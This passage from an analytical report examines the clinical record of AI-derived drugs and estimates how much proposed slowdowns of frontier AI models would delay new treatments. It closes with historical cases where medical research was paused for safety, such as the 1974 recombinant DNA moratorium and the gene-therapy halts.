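Takeda then tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu, a rival pill that also blocks TYK2. By week 16, skin was completely clear in 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% of those on Sotyktu. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients and that the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, a Nimbus scientist suggests that zasocitinib works better because it blocks more of TYK2's activity. By the company's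 calculations, a normal dose blocks about 91% of that activity over a day, compared with 24% for Sotyktu.

The drug therefore seems to be an improvement, and careful computation probably helped. But Sotyktu has been on sale since 2022, so AI did not discover that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The medical benefit is also modest compared with curing cancer. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that only injected drugs had previously cleared skin this well, so many patients would mainly gain the convenience of a pill.

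### Newer Phase 3 results, and failures

In August 2026, Moderna and Merck announced a successful Phase 3 trial of intismeran, a cancer therapy made separately for each patient. The companies sequence the patient's tumour, and an algorithm picks the mutations that the immune system is most likely to recognise. Moderna then makes messenger RNA that trains the patient's immune system to attack cells with those mutations.

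The trial enrolled 1,137 people whose melanoma had been removed. Two-thirds were randomly assigned to intismeran plus the existing drug pembrolizumab, and the rest to pembrolizumab alone. Those who got both went significantly longer without the cancer returning, according to AJMC's *Moderna, Merck mRNA Cancer Vaccine Succeeds in Late-Stage Trial* (2026). OncLive (2026) reports that in an earlier trial with 157 patients, the combination cut the risk of recurrence or death by 49% over five years, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 71%.

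Intismeran may matter more to patients than any other drug in this section. But the trial doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because that would have required giving intismeran to both groups and having the algorithm pick mutations for only one. Primack and Rychlewski consider the trial a notable exception to their scepticism, but they class it as decision-making for individual patients, not as drug development at large.

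Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, and is now testing it in two Phase 3 trials with 786 planned participants each. Patients would need an injection only every six months. Results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029.

Several other drugs have failed. In 2020 Exscientia promoted a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder as the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials, but its partner dropped it after Phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema cream failed a Phase 2a trial in 2023. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion used AI to choose a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, and that a mid-stage trial found it safe but produced little evidence that it worked. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial, according to Bilodeau. In 2025 Schrödinger,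 whose simulation software Nimbus had used for zasocitinib, abandoned a leukaemia drug after two patients in a Phase 1 trial died.

The failed drugs show that companies using AI still pick targets that don't work. But nearly nine in ten of all drugs that enter trials fail, so a list of failures isn't evidence that AI makes drugs worse.

### Isomorphic Labs' first trials

Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet created in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, had not announced a human trial by mid-November 2026. Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025. That July, Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to develop its own cancer and immunology drugs and take them into early trials. Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, later put the target at late 2026.

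On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion and had positive results from preclinical work (tests done before human trials). Hassabis said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials". Delays of a year or two are common in drug development, and investors evidently remain confident. But so far the company has succeeded only in the laboratory and on computer benchmarks.

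### An old drug with a new use

The best evidence that AI has saved lives comes from baricitinib, a pill that doctors already prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI searched a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases for a possible COVID-19 treatment, and suggested baricitinib.

The British RECOVERY trial later tested baricitinib in 8,156 people in hospital with COVID-19. Within 28 days, 12% of those who received the drug died, compared with 14% of those who did not. The FDA approved this use in 2022. Human researchers guided the search, and doctors might well have tried baricitinib without AI, since they were testing other drugs that calm the immune system. Still, AI helped identify a treatment within weeks of the outbreak. This was possible because the drug already existed, so its makers could skip the years of chemistry and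 early safety testing.

### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

In 2024, analysts led by the Boston Consulting Group published *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, the first systematic estimate of these drugs' success rates. Among drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI, 80 to 90% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with the industry's usual rate of about half. In Phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is typical for the industry.

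These figures, which advocates still quote, rest on very few drugs. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, and in Phase 2, four of ten did. The true Phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the study can't show whether AI made success in that phase much more likely or much less likely.

In May 2026, the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, published an update comparing AI-enabled drugs at small companies with other drugs at similar companies over the latest three years. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for the AI-enabled drugs, substantially higher than for the others. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-enabled drugs had completed Phase 3 for a useful comparison.

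Roland makes a good argument that AI is not just pushing weak drugs through Phase 1. If it were, a larger share would then fail in Phase 2, and that has not happened. If 75% of drugs pass Phase 1 instead of Paul's 54%, and 34% of those pass Phase 2 as usual, about 26 of every 100 drugs survive both phases instead of 18. This pattern also fits what AI does well, because companies have a lot of data on chemistry, which largely determines whether a molecule is safe and well absorbed, while whether it helps patients depends on the target.

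IQVIA checked that AI was involved in each drug, which left it with a small sample. Companies chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them could explain the gap. For example, companies that use AI may prefer well-understood targets, where unpleasant surprises are less common. "Success" usually means that a company moved the drug to the next phase, and a well-funded company may advance a drug that another would drop. Across the industry, success rates did not change in 2025, and development slowed to match its slowest pace of the past decade.

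The term "AI-derived" is also loosely defined. For most of the drugs in IQVIA's sample, developers used AI to design a molecule for a known target. For fewer drugs, they used it to find the target, and for only a handful, they used it for both. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in human trials in early 2026 but warns against treating such totals as authoritative, because each publisher uses its own definition.

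The choice of definition matters most in Phase 3, where there are so few drugs. A strict definition, requiring AI to have found the target and designed the molecule, leaves only rentosertib, which has no Phase 3 results yet. A looser one adds zasocitinib and intismeran, which both succeeded. But it should also include ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug that researchers found by using machine learning to analyse the behaviour of mice, and which failed two Phase 3 trials in 2023. Companies have a reason to mention AI when a drug succeeds and to leave it out when one fails, so informal lists probably overstate AI's success.

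### What specialised models have achieved

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is AI's greatest achievement in biology. Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Determining a protein's shape experimentally can take years. Structural biologist Daniela Rhodes grew the first crystals of the nucleosome core, a structure that packages DNA, in 1976, and researchers needed another 21 years to determine its atomic structure. AlphaFold's free database now holds predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

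Protein shapes suited AI unusually well, as Timmerman Report explains. Biologists had spent decades determining structures that the model could learn from, and related proteins fold in similar ways even across very different species, so the model could learn about many proteins from each example. Researchers have no comparable data for predicting whether a drug will help a patient. The same experiment on the same type of cell can give different results in two laboratories. A protein's shape can show a chemist where a drug might attach, but not whether attaching there would help a patient. In People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026), Rhodes also stresses that AlphaFold's output is "still a prediction".

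Specialised models are still improving quickly. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. The test used cases unlike those the system had trained on, which matters because new drugs are often unlike old ones.

Other models now design molecules that work in experiments. Drug Target Review (2026) describes several such results from early 2026, including a chain of 12 amino acids that kills *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This molecule is far from being a medicine, but laboratory tests are better evidence than a high benchmark score.

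### What general-purpose models have achieved

Frontier models have a shorter record in biology, and so far it consists of ideas and laboratory results rather than drugs with trial results. Scientists probably use them most often for reading. bearablylight writes in *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* that language models increasingly collect evidence from papers and patient data to rank possible targets. Similar tools search medical records for people eligible for a trial. Scientists also save time on code and writing, in many small ways that are hard to measure.

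In 2025 Google built an "AI co-scientist" in which several copies of its general-purpose Gemini 2.0 model proposed and criticised hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, asked it for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested three kinds of target, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in liver tissue his team had grown in the laboratory. Drugs for the two targets Peltz had picked himself did not, though with so few targets the difference could partly be luck. One of the successful drugs was already on sale for a type of cancer, which would make it easier to test in patients.

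In an experiment reported in February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks gave a frontier model more control. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, it designed more than 36,000 reactions, using the results of each round to plan the next. It cut the cost of producing a standard test protein by 40% compared with the best previous method. Cheaper proteins could help many laboratories, but GPT-5 was working on a problem that gave it clear measurements within days. Shaywitz expects AI to do well under those conditions, which researchers do not have when they choose a target for Alzheimer's disease.

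These experiments show that frontier models can do useful biology, but not how much better a newer model would do than an older one. Both models used in the experiments are now well behind the frontier.

The distinction between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear. Isomorphic says it combines its specialised models with AI agents that reason about complex biological systems. If researchers use a general model to choose which proteins to study and a specialised one to design the molecules, an improvement in either could lead to a better drug.

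### Diagnosis is a separate achievement

The evidence for AI is stronger in diagnosis than in drug discovery. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those who read the scans the usual way, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Researchers randomly assigned the women, so this comparison is much more reliable than comparisons of AI-derived drugs with other drugs.

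Finding a tumour earlier can save a life because the patient gets an existing treatment sooner, but this is not evidence that AI will produce new treatments. The software in the Swedish trial was also a specialised model, and the proposed limits would mostly not apply to such models.

### How optimists and sceptics read the record

Optimists point to the trend. Roland concludes that AI's role in drug development has moved "from prospective to operational". Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, says his teams routinely solve problems that have stalled traditional research for decades. Isomorphic was raising money at the time, and outsiders cannot check the work he describes because it is unpublished.

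Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of molecules, is not troubled that scientists can't fully explain an AI model's predictions. He points out that doctors already use medicines nobody fully understands, and that regulators ask for evidence that a drug works rather than a complete explanation of how. He expects companies to try drugs on computer models of patients before human trials, but not instead of them. Rhodes calls this "science fiction still", because people react to drugs so differently.

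Sceptics judge AI by its results in patients. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), the chemist Andreas Bender, Shaywitz and their co-authors call the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They distinguish finding a drug from finding a ligand, which is a molecule that binds to a target. Chemists know of more than a million ligands, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market, so a tool that finds more ligands does not address the main shortage.

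Primack and Rychlewski report that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but few of the companies' medicines have moved past Phase 2. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor they asked, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with the expensive work of running trials at hundreds of sites. The chemist and writer Derek Lowe doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the biological data that AI would need.

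The lack of approvals is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. On Paul's figures, a drug takes about eight years to get from its first human trial to approval, and few AI-derived drugs entered trials before 2020, so few would be on sale yet even if AI were working very well. The ordinary success rate of these drugs in Phase 2 is a better argument, because dozens of them have had time to get that far. If AI had become much better at choosing targets, the Phase 2 success rate should have begun to show it, though a moderate improvement could still be hidden in such small samples.

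The same delay limits what anyone can conclude about frontier models. If researchers used a 2026 model to choose a target and design a drug in 18 months, as quickly as Insilico did, the drug would enter Phase 2 in about 2030, after a year of animal tests and a year and a half in Phase 1.

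## Would slower frontier models mean later treatments?

Slower frontier models would probably delay some treatments, though usually by less time than the models are delayed. Patients waiting for a drug already in trials would wait almost no longer, but those who need a discovery beyond the reach of today's AI might wait longer by the full length of the slowdown. How many treatments fall into each group depends on what limits the pace of medical research, and many of its steps would take just as long with smarter researchers or better software.

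### What limits intelligence in biology

Economists ask how much an extra worker would add to a farm's harvest, which depends on whether the farm is short of workers or short of land. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

He thinks the main limits in biology are the speed of the physical world, the quality of data, and complexity. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take years. Scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each depends on the result of the last. They have plenty of data, but little of it separates one cause from the thousands of other processes in the same cell. Trials in people add legal requirements and bureaucracy, some of which he considers unnecessary.

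Amodei thinks many biologists underrate future AI when they conclude that it can analyse data better but can't supply better data. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines it doing a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments, directing robots or human assistants, and inventing new instruments.

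His forecast depends on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He writes that they had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He infers that researchers clever enough to make the connections could find hundreds more such discoveries. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten assumes that AI would make such discoveries ten times as fast. He doubts that biology could advance 100 years in one, because some experiments have to happen in sequence, however many others run in parallel.

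CRISPR supports this argument less well than he suggests. Japanese scientists found the repeated DNA in 1987, but nobody could tell what it was for until databases held enough virus genomes to compare it with. Even a genius would not have had that data in 1990. Around 2005, several teams noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses.

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, since researchers need a huge trial to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast. But the vaccine trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading so widely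 that enough people in the placebo groups caught it within months. In a trial of a pill to prevent Alzheimer's disease, too few people in the placebo group would develop the disease in that time, however well the pill worked.

### More ideas than scientists can test

The best recent evidence on where AI helps scientists is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, its own inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

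About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Checking AI's work also takes time. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

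These figures have some weaknesses. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. They worked in many fields besides medicine and estimated their own time savings, which people do badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those AI tools are long out of date, but people have probably not become better at judging their own speed.

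A backlog can grow without research slowing down. A laboratory that thinks of twice as many experiments but runs the same number is no worse off, and may choose better ones. But more ideas alone would help it little, so a stronger model would be useful mainly if it were better at picking which ideas to test or made testing faster.

Testing is much harder to speed up in biology than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof almost as soon as an AI system has written it, so the system can try huge numbers of ideas and learn from each. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. Robots help with some tests, but James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated research systems, told Hall that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals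 is much harder to automate.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also describes testing as a problem. It says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

### Koller's missing data

Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, thinks the most serious bottleneck comes before any drug exists. She argues that companies have become good at making drugs that hit a chosen target, but often choose targets that don't change the course of the disease. She blames this for the failure of more than 90% of the drugs that enter trials. The high failure rate in Phase 2 suggests that she is largely right, though some drugs fail because they are toxic or because the company runs out of money.

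Companies are also pursuing fewer new drug targets. According to DeepTech's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告* (2026), a Chinese article about Koller's essay, the number of new targets entering development each year fell from about 100 in the mid-2010s to 30 in 2024, while the number of active drug programmes worldwide rose from about 11,000 to 21,000. Around a quarter of all programmes now focus on the same 38 targets. Better AI for designing molecules could make this worse by making it even cheaper to produce another drug for a familiar target.

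To find good new targets, researchers need to know what causes a disease. The largest collections of cell data cover hundreds of millions of cells, but most of the data describes cells that nobody has altered. If diseased cells contain a lot of some protein, the protein may be a cause of the disease or a result of it. If it is only a result, removing it would not cure the disease. Scientists can tell the difference by intervening, for example by switching off a gene and recording what the cell does. Koller estimates that a good causal map of human biology would take about 1,000 times as much data from such experiments as exists now. A stronger model could not get this data by reading every published paper, because nobody has done most of the experiments.

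Koller has a stake in this argument, because insitro's business is producing such data. By 2026 the company had spent eight years on it and was still preparing its first human trial. Her estimate is also a rough order of magnitude, and biologists have closed gaps that large before. *The Age of Programmable Biology* (Diamandis, 2026) notes that sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs roughly $200 today. The first thousandfold drop took about eight years and came from better machines.

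Amodei could reply that powerful AI would be good at inventing the next such machine. He treats the shortage of data as a problem that enough intelligence can solve fairly quickly, while Koller stresses that more chips don't make cells grow faster. If she is right, laboratories could use a one-year slowdown to collect data that the next model would have needed anyway.

### A drug that takes 12 years

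To see how much these limits matter, suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with five years of research before human trials and seven years of trials and review. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gives a similar average of 13 years, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI cutting costs of drug development*.

If AI makes the early research *s* times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the drug takes 5/*s* + 7 years. Doubling the speed cuts the total to 9.5 years, which saves two and a half years. A tenfold speed-up cuts it to 7.5, which saves two more. Any further speed-up saves six months at most, because the later stages still take seven years. If today's models have already given a company most of the first doubling, it already has most of the largest saving.

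Koller estimates in an essay that AI could cut development time by 11 to 17%, or 1.3 to 2 years in this example. Making the early research about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast would save the same amount of time. Andreessen Horowitz published the essay, although its co-founder Marc Andreessen opposes any slowdown.

The example changes a lot if AI also picks better targets. Most drugs fail, so patients often wait through several attempts. Suppose researchers try one target after another, each with a one-in-four chance of working. Each failure takes nine years, five of research and four of trials, and the successful attempt takes 12. On average they fail three times before they succeed, so patients wait 3 × 9 + 12 = 39 years.

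If AI raised the odds to one in two, researchers would fail only once on average, and patients would wait 21 years. Patients would also wait 21 years if early research became ten times as fast and the odds stayed the same. With both improvements, they would wait 12 years. Companies test several targets at once, so the actual waits are shorter and the gains smaller. But better targets could still save patients far more time than the seven-year minimum for a single drug suggests. Critics of a slowdown therefore have a strong case if stronger models would choose targets much better than today's. So far, AI-derived drugs have done no better than others in Phase 2, where better targets should improve results.

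AI could also shorten trials. If it cut them from seven years to four, a drug whose early research went ten times faster would take 4.5 years in total. If Amodei is right that a very effective drug could get through trials in about a year, the total would be about 18 months. To shorten trials for slow diseases, researchers would need an early sign, such as something in the blood, that reliably predicts how patients will fare years later. AI could help find one, but researchers would have to follow patients for those years at least once to confirm that it works.

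### What a one-year delay would do

A one-year delay in stronger models would hardly affect drugs already in human trials. Their makers have chosen the molecule, and the remaining work is mostly giving it to patients and waiting for results. A better model might find volunteers sooner or write the application for approval faster, which could save weeks or perhaps a few months.

Early research would take somewhat longer if teams had to keep using today's models. Suppose a project has just begun early research that would take five years without AI. Today's AI makes the work twice as fast, and a model due in a year would make it four times as fast. Without a slowdown, the team does two years' worth of work in the first year and the remaining three years' worth in nine months, finishing in 21 months. If the new model comes a year late, the team finishes in 27 months, a delay of six months. A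 longer slowdown would delay this project by nine months at most, because the team could finish with today's model in 30 months.

Discoveries that need a model nobody has built yet, perhaps one that picks much better targets, could be a full year late. This would be the worst case for patients, but nobody knows how many discoveries it would affect. A company that chose a bad target shortly before such a model arrived could lose more than a year if it continued its trial without rechecking the target.

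The table applies this reasoning to the proposed slowdowns. The delays to stronger models come from estimates by Lifland and by Larsen and Dean, except for the ten-year figure, which is a round number standing in for the many years of slowdown Lifland would prefer. The other columns are illustrations and assume that early research on a new drug works as in the example above.

| Slowdown | Delay to stronger models | Drug already in trials | Project just begun with today's models | Discovery that needs a future model |
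|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 2 to 4 weeks | Almost none | 1 to 2 weeks | Up to 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | Almost none | 1 to 2.5 months | Up to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About 1 year | Almost none | About 6 months | Up to 1 year |
| Ten-year slowdown | 10 years | Almost none | About 9 months | Up to 10 years |

The delays from the short slowdowns are all small compared with the 12 years it takes to develop a drug. The ten-year slowdown would also have little effect on projects that today's models can handle, but it could keep a generation of patients from getting treatments that depend on better models.

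These delays would take years to affect which drugs patients can get. The version of AlphaFold that made it famous appeared in 2020, and six years later Isomorphic Labs had still not announced a human trial. *The Oncology Advantage* (Giani, 2026) reports that the company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, partly to get its programmes to that stage. If a new model in 2027 took six years to produce a drug candidate, and trials then took seven, patients would get the drug around 2040.

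Delays could be even shorter if drug candidates have to queue for trials. Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI, expects "drug abundance", with more candidates than the industry can handle in the near term, as Pearlman describes. If a company already has three promising drugs and money to test only one, a fourth that arrives a year late may not delay treatment unless it is better than the others.

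### Learning to use the models that exist

Many laboratories are still learning to use the AI they already have. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide said they used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024. Only 27% thought they had adequate training.

Even scientists who use AI a lot use it for a narrow range of work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is not surprising, since all three researchers work for OpenAI and the scientists had signed up for its product. The usage data are more informative because they record what scientists did. Many of these scientists could probably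 get more out of current models by using them to plan experiments or analyse results.

This only partly weakens the case that a short slowdown would do much harm. A few expert teams may account for most breakthroughs, and they adopt new models within days. Stronger models can also need less checking and instruction, which makes them easier for a busy laboratory to use. In that case, a scientist who waits for the next model may catch up faster than one who takes a course on the current one.

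General-purpose models may also help far more scientists than specialised ones do. Fengli Xu, a professor at Tsinghua University, sometimes asks audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research, and few raise their hands. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90% say yes, according to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. A general model that could reliably do a junior researcher's job would help nearly every laboratory, and a slowdown might postpone it. But the audiences' answers don't show how much better than today's models it would have to be.

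Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models for analysis, code and manuscripts alongside specialised models for predictions in their own field. A slowdown that spared specialised models could therefore still reduce what scientists get out of them, though the study does not measure by how much.

### If AI improves itself very quickly

Critics of a slowdown can reply that all these examples, in which a model makes some steps two or ten times as fast, understate what AI could do, because AI that builds better AI might soon surpass every human scientist. Much of the seven years of trials and review also comes from rules, paperwork and poor substitutes for human biology, all of which people could change. Amodei similarly expects limits other than intelligence to slow progress at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by developing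 laboratory tests that replace work on live animals.

Suppose critics of a slowdown are right that, from 2028, powerful AI would bring ten years of medical progress every year. A one-year slowdown would delay the start to 2029. Medicine would then advance by one ordinary year in 2028 instead of ten, and would stay about nine ordinary years of progress behind where it would have been. For comparison, nine years ago doctors had no mRNA vaccines and no approved CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease.

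But each treatment would still arrive less than a year late. The advances otherwise expected by the end of 2028 would be complete about eleven months into 2029, because ordinary progress in 2028 would already have produced some of them. Very fast AI greatly increases the number of treatments that a delay postpones, but none is postponed by longer than the delay. Critics who say that a short slowdown would set medicine back by a decade are right if they mean how advanced medicine would be on a given date, but patients would not wait a decade longer for treatments.

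Short waits can also add up. If AI needs six more generations to become extremely powerful, as Häggström optimistically assumes, six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days.

Very fast progress in AI would also leave physical experiments further behind. Governments and companies could reduce the harm from a slowdown by using the time to work on the slow parts of medical research. For example, they could build automated laboratories, collect data and prepare hospitals to run more trials, so that more of what powerful AI needs is in place when it arrives.

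### Faster trials and better data

Some of the largest gains for patients don't require a stronger model. In the 12-year example, cutting a year from trials and review would bring every new drug to patients a year sooner, whether or not AI was involved. It would also speed up some drugs already in trials, which a better model would barely affect.

The British RECOVERY trial shows how much time researchers can save. In March 2020 it enrolled its first COVID-19 patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. They ran it in ordinary hospitals and kept the forms short. Within about 100 days, the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Researchers could not match that speed for a disease that develops over decades, but they could copy the quick start and the simple forms.

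Companies in China often used to wait more than a year for permission to begin a clinical trial. Since a rule change in 2018, they have been able to start if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, points out that Chinese biotech companies now account for more than half of big Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. Faster trials are only one reason for this growth, alongside lower costs and heavy investment.

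Teslo also cites the decline in new drugs per dollar of research, which continued for decades while scientific tools got far better. The decline has eased in the past decade, and it has several causes, including the difficulty of improving on good drugs that already exist. Still, it is a reason not to assume that better tools will automatically bring more medicines. When she made this case at a dinner, someone from an AI laboratory replied that AI would soon be extremely persuasive, apparently meaning that it could overcome political obstacles too. That would be a benefit of stronger models, but many people would also consider it a danger.

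Better data can improve the choice of targets. In 2024 the geneticist Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Companies can collect more of that evidence without waiting for a new model. Diamandis reports that in October 2026 a group including the US National Institutes of Health, the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub and Google DeepMind committed $1.8 billion to generating biological data for AI. The gap Koller describes is too large for that money to close unless the cost per experiment also falls steeply.

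None of this refutes the critics, because a country could speed up both its trials and its AI, and patients would be worse off under a slowdown than if it did both. But a government could combine a modest slowdown with trial reform and leave most patients better off than they are now. A reform that saved a year would fully make up for a one-year delay in AI, even for discoveries that need a future model. No trial reform could fully make up for a ten-year delay, since the trials and review in the example last only seven years.

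## What happened to medicine when research was slowed for safety before?

Governments and scientists have slowed medical research before, so there is some evidence of how much caution harms patients. A short halt on a few kinds of experiment seems to have done medicine little harm. Restrictions that lasted for years, or that came as investors lost confidence, set research back further, though it later recovered. Nobody has a good estimate of how many patients died for lack of a treatment in any of the four cases below. The limit on stem-cell funding differs from the others because it was imposed for moral reasons rather than to prevent accidents.

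| Restriction | Who imposed it | What it stopped | How long it lasted | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | About seven months, followed by safety rules | Other genetic research |
| Gene therapy, 2000 and 2003 | The FDA | All human trials at one institute; later, trials of one technique | The institute's programme never reopened; the 2003 halt lasted about three months | Laboratory work, and other trials with closer monitoring |
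| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | President George W. Bush | Federal money for research on new cell lines | Seven and a half years | Research on existing lines, and anything that states, companies or donors paid for |
| Dangerous viruses, 2014 | The White House | Federal money for experiments that might make three kinds of virus more dangerous | Just over three years | Tracking of natural viruses, most vaccine and drug research, and exempted projects |

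### Recombinant DNA and human insulin

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague warned him that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is widely used in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

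In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on splicing in DNA from animal viruses. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere complied, although many protested. That can only be true of scientists who worked in the open, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to engineer germs as weapons and did not stop it.

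About 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They already hoped to engineer bacteria to make insulin (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). Most agreed to resume work under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, from an ordinary bench (level P1) to a sealed room with airlocks and showers (P4). Some also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

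Insulin was the first medicine to come out of this research. In 1978 scientists at the new company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital in California got *E. coli* to make human insulin, and the FDA approved it in October 1982. The 1974 halt probably caused little or no delay, because fast methods of reading DNA only appeared in 1977. Even a delay of the full seven months would have caused few deaths, since people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

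The rules that followed the halt probably slowed research more than the halt did. A Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert was also trying to make human insulin, but the rules required P4 containment for work with the natural human gene. In September 1978 the team took its equipment to Porton Down, a British military research centre, and worked there for weeks, but rat DNA contaminated the experiment. Genentech's partners had built their insulin gene from chemicals, and the rules restricted synthetic DNA much less. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years, as experience showed the dangers were minimal.

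A short delay could have mattered more for other medicines, such as growth hormone. Doctors used to treat some children with growth hormone taken from dead bodies. In France, contaminated hormone, given mostly between 1983 and 1985, infected children with Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and more than 100 died. In October 1985, the FDA approved growth hormone made by bacteria. The rules of the 1970s may have contributed to some of these deaths if they delayed that product by even a few months, but nobody has worked out whether they did.

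Berg later argued that early caution helped the technology succeed. The National Library of Medicine similarly says that the moratorium "slowed progress briefly" and that common rules then reassured the public. Berg was defending his own decision, but he had a point about public fear. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, even though the NIH rules were already in force. Without those rules, other cities might have imposed similar or harsher restrictions.

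### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving patients a working copy of a faulty gene, usually carried into their cells by a modified virus. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled a rare liver disorder with pills and diet, volunteered for a gene therapy safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors injected him with a modified cold virus. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

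Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) reports that investigators found researchers had not told Gelsinger about earlier patients' side effects or about two monkeys killed by high doses of similar viruses. Across gene-therapy experiments, 691 volunteers had died or fallen ill over the previous seven years, and researchers had reported only 39 of these cases as promptly as the rules required.

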